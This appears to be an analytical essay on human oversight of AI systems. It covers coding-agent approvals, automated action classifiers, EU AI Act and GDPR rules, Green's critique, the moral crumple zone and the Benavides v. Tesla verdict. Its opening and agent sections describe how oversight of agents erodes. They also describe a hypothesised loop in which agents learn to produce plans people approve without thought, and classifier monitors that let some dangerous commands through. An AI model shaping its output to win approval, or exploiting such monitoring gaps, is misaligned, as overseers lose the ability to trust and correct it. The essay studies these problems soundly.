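Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over the work that once made its user look for evidence and weigh alternatives, and leaves the user with a stream of requests to approve. The user tires, loses touch with the work and eventually loses some of the skill needed to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as signs of success and train agents on them, agents would learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

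There is fairly little direct evidence on agents, mainly the interviews by Dhanorkar and co-authors and developers' own accounts of how dull approving agents' actions has become. In the interviews, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and felt distant from the code they had to review. These reports show that overseeing agents is difficult and often tedious, but nobody measured ability before and after, so they don't show that anyone's declined.

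The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and most of the rest is inferred from other settings. The argument that monitoring erodes skill and awareness comes from Bainbridge and later research on automation, and the evidence that people accept wrong advice comes largely from studies of decision aids and chatbots. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent.

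The test with dangerous commands supports the narrower claim that people get worse at oversight during a session. It can't show whether months of oversight erode the underlying ability. Finding that out would require a long-term comparison, as it would for deskilling in pilots and doctors.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is good. But experienced users interrupt agents more, which looks like some adaptation and fits poorly with the idea that using agents steadily makes people passive.

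### Asking less and limiting the damage

If attention is scarce, an agent should ask fewer and better questions. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a decision about direction than with yet another command in a long series. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at chosen points within a task to confirming only at the end. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together. However, the participants' preference doesn't show that they would detect more errors, and if a batch is too large, people again have to review code that nobody has followed.

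Less depends on the reviewer when an agent's actions can be undone. If the agent works on a copy of the files, the user can discard a bad result even if the review comes late. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests make clear whether an action can be undone, so that people know when to be most careful. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, and even a reversible mistake does harm until someone notices it.

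Permission limits, once set, work without anyone's attention. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, enforces such limits well, but Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and people tend to grant broad access to avoid the trouble.

Letting users write an agent's limits themselves may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written rules with approving each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and the rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated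 approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

Automated pre-screening has the strongest quantitative support. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for most individual and team users. It lets safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. However, the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's own test. After Anthropic strengthened it against synthetic attacks, it still missed 7 per cent of a set of them.

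A person who sees only the actions the classifier blocks can't catch mistakes among those it allows. Someone has to check a sample of the allowed actions, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to test whether people still notice them. Anthropic continues to advise users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is sensible only if there are few enough reviews to do properly, because a programmer who has clicked through fifty requests in an afternoon is unlikely to check the next one carefully, even if it is important.

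## Human oversight as a legal requirement, and who is blamed when it fails

Programmers can mostly decide how closely to check a coding agent, but for some other uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, EU legislators have decided that a person must be able to oversee the system. This turns the human-in-the-loop assumption into a legal duty, which can affect who is blamed when the overseer misses something.

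### What the EU AI Act requires

The current text of the AI Act's main rule on oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

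- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

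Together, the two articles address most of the five conditions a person needs to compensate for a machine's failures. They don't mention the practice people need to keep a skill or the time a reviewer should have for each case, though a court might read both into "training" and "support". The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak, because teaching the flight-simulation students about it reduced only one of its two kinds of error.

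Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. An experiment would give reviewers cases with known answers.

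Suppose a bank mixes 50 wrong recommendations in with correct ones, and its reviewers catch 20. Their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 54 per cent, so even a test of this size gives only a rough estimate. The bank would also have to count the correct recommendations that the reviewers overturned.

For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings may lead to an arrest.

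None of this applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. An amendment published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

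Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software that went on sale in November 2027, and Article 14 would never apply to it unless its design changed significantly.

### A right to human intervention and a duty of judgement

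As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to list the conditions under which such decisions are allowed.

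The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could add a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a similar approach to designing oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance, not an interpretation of the law.

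The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is looser. Its 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a commander may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to use the weapon.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and defends keeping people responsible for systems they don't directly control. Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore tells pilots, who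 remain responsible for the aircraft, to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

The example shows that requiring direct control in every case would sometimes make things worse. But a catapult launch is short and nearly the same each time, while a weapon searching for targets may end up in situations nobody tested. A flexible word like "appropriate" can cover both, but it makes it hard to tell when someone has broken the rule.

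### Green's argument against oversight rules

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that such rules can do more harm than good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify using algorithms in important decisions partly by requiring people to check them.
2. The evidence shows that people cannot perform the checks these policies expect of them.
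3. The checks therefore don't prevent the harms that made them seem necessary.
4. The requirement still makes flawed algorithms look safe, so it legitimises their use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.
5. An agency should therefore first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan.

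The second premise is too strong if it means that people can never catch automation's errors. People corrected most of an AI's errors when classifying birds, and drivers in the obstacle experiment avoided nearly everything the automation missed. The premise is much better supported for a tired official reviewing a long queue of mostly correct recommendations.

The fourth premise is a causal claim that is hard to test, but cases the EDPS describes make it plausible. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and flagged supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting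 debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

In both cases, the human check gave less protection than it seemed to. But neither case shows that the organisation would have dropped or fixed the system if it could not have cited a human check. It might have used the same software with no check.

Green's conclusion is better supported than his premises. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency can't assume that its own version works, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence. But the agency should test its existing procedure the same way. Otherwise, requiring evidence could block a new system and preserve human decisions that are worse than those the system would produce.

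### Conditions for oversight that works

One reply to Green is that legislators can specify what overseers need instead of abandoning human oversight. The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and co-authors. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

Poland's public employment services illustrate how the conditions can fail. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

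Most research on automation assumes that the person wants to catch errors, so the condition about intentions is easy to overlook. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better displays and more time won't help much if the overseer doesn't want to correct the error.

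The EDPS also recommends sufficient time for review, training that includes examples of the system's failures, protection for staff who override the system, and regular external audits. For example, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with approvals of AI agents' actions, an auditor would also need to know how often police followed the system when it was wrong.

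When there are too many decisions to check, reviewers can examine a sample. This can reveal a pattern of errors, but it doesn't help someone who was wrongly refused a benefit if their case isn't in the sample. The EDPS also suggests having two people review a decision, though a second person did not help in the flight simulation.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An official may have the time, authority and information to override a credit score and still be worse than the software at predicting who will repay. The EDPS regards oversight as one safeguard among several and accepts that it can't make up for a defective system. Its position is closer to Green's than it may seem, since both want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it.

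### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for the behaviour of a system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447.

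A legal duty of oversight can create this problem by naming a responsible person without giving them the means to do the job. Gaube and colleagues write that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility but "not the agency, to prevent harm". After an accident, it is easier to blame an operator who failed to press a button than to reconstruct years of decisions about design, staffing and training.

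Experiments provide some evidence that the public assigns blame this way. In 2022 Niek Beckers and co-authors asked people to judge crashes involving partially automated cars. Participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In 2020 Edmond Awad and co-authors had reported that when a human driver and an automated car sharing control both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

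These results show that people can recognise a driver's reduced ability and still not excuse the driver. But the participants judged descriptions of crashes, without a trial's evidence or a judge's instructions. Some may have reasoned that a driver who turns on the automation accepts the duty to watch it. That view is defensible if the driver knows how hard it will be to keep watching, but many drivers probably don't.

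The idea of a crumple zone can also lead people to excuse human operators too much. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, which fits Elish's description. But the driver chose to look at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The company and the driver can both be at fault, and it is hard to divide the responsibility between them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

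A Miami jury had to make such a division in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

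Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. She had not agreed to supervise the car or ride in it. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, but before the trial the judge largely rejected that argument and let the main design-defect claims go to the jury. *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence's side by the law firm WSHB, describes the alleged defects as letting drivers turn Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and doing too little to monitor their attention.

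The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The driver did not take all the blame, so the verdict only partly fits the moral crumple zone. The jury seems to have accepted that a driver can be badly at fault while the manufacturer is also responsible for how it designed and sold a system that depends on the driver's attention. But the division of fault doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to each alleged defect. McGee also had more control than most people in Elish's cases. Tesla has pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

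The division affects what companies build. Suppose a camera that watches the driver adds $50 to the cost of a car and, in every 100,000 cars, prevents one crash that does $10 million of harm. It prevents $100 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting. But a carmaker that pays a third of the cost of crashes saves only about $33 per car, so it has no financial reason to fit the camera unless buyers want it. Punitive damages can change this. Tesla's total bill was nearly six times its share of the compensation, and at that rate the camera would save the carmaker about $190 per car. However, awards far above the harm done could discourage companies from selling systems that would prevent more crashes than they cause.

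Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supporting Tesla argues that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver, McGee, about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court could still reverse the verdict or reduce the award.

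### Four purposes of a human role

Another reply to Green is that people do more in automated decisions than catch errors. In 2023 the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed correcting errors as only one of several roles for a human in the loop, alongside others such as protecting dignity and providing accountability. For judging the evidence, it helps to separate four purposes:

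| Purpose | What the person must be able to do | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching errors | Tell wrong outputs from right ones in time to act | Errors get through, or the person overturns correct outputs |
| Authorising | Understand what they are permitting and be free to refuse | The person approves by habit |
| Answering for the outcome | Influence how the organisation uses the system, and explain that use | The person takes the blame for something they could not have changed |
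| Hearing objections | Consider new evidence and change the decision | Appeals fail whatever the evidence |

Most research on vigilance, complacency and automation bias concerns catching errors. It also has some bearing on authorising actions, since a person who no longer reads requests isn't really deciding anything. But the person authorising an action doesn't need to be more accurate than the machine. A commander may be worse than software at recognising a vehicle in a blurred image and still be the right person to decide whether an attack is worth the risk to civilians nearby, because that decision depends on values and legal authority as well as recognition.

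The person who answers for the outcome needs even less skill at spotting errors, since they don't have to watch the system at all, and it is often better if they don't. A hospital director who chose the software, set the staffing and saw the test results had far more influence over the software's failures than the radiologist who missed one at the end of a shift. Evidence that operators make poor monitors is therefore a reason to hold someone else responsible rather than nobody. Gaube and colleagues' framework allows for this by separating people who oversee individual outputs from those who monitor the system over time or enforce legal and contractual obligations.

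Hearing appeals can work even where routine checking fails, because the people affected help select the cases. Suppose software makes 10,000 benefit decisions and gets 98 per cent right, and all 200 errors are wrongful refusals. An official who reviews every decision improves accuracy only if they are more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If 100 of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 300 who were rightly refused, one appeal in four is justified. An official who reviews only the appeals needs to be just over three times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Claimants can also supply facts the software never had, such as a letter from an employer.

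However, even a perfect appeals officer would leave the other 100 errors in place, because a right to object doesn't help people who don't understand the decision or don't have time to fight it. Automation bias can also lead an officer to defer to the software when reviewing an appeal, so the evidence about catching errors is still relevant.

The dignity argument for human review is that a person who loses a benefit or a job is entitled to have another person listen and give reasons, even if the outcome stays the same. A ten-second review doesn't provide that, and telling the person that someone has considered their case would be misleading. If proper hearings made decisions less accurate, experiments could estimate how many more wrong decisions resulted, but a government would still have to decide whether the hearings justified them.

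Different people can serve these purposes. A hospital could let software clear some scans alone, make its medical director answerable for that choice, and have a doctor review the scan of any patient who objects. Nobody would be checking for errors as they happened, so the hospital would have to show that the software was safe enough without that check.
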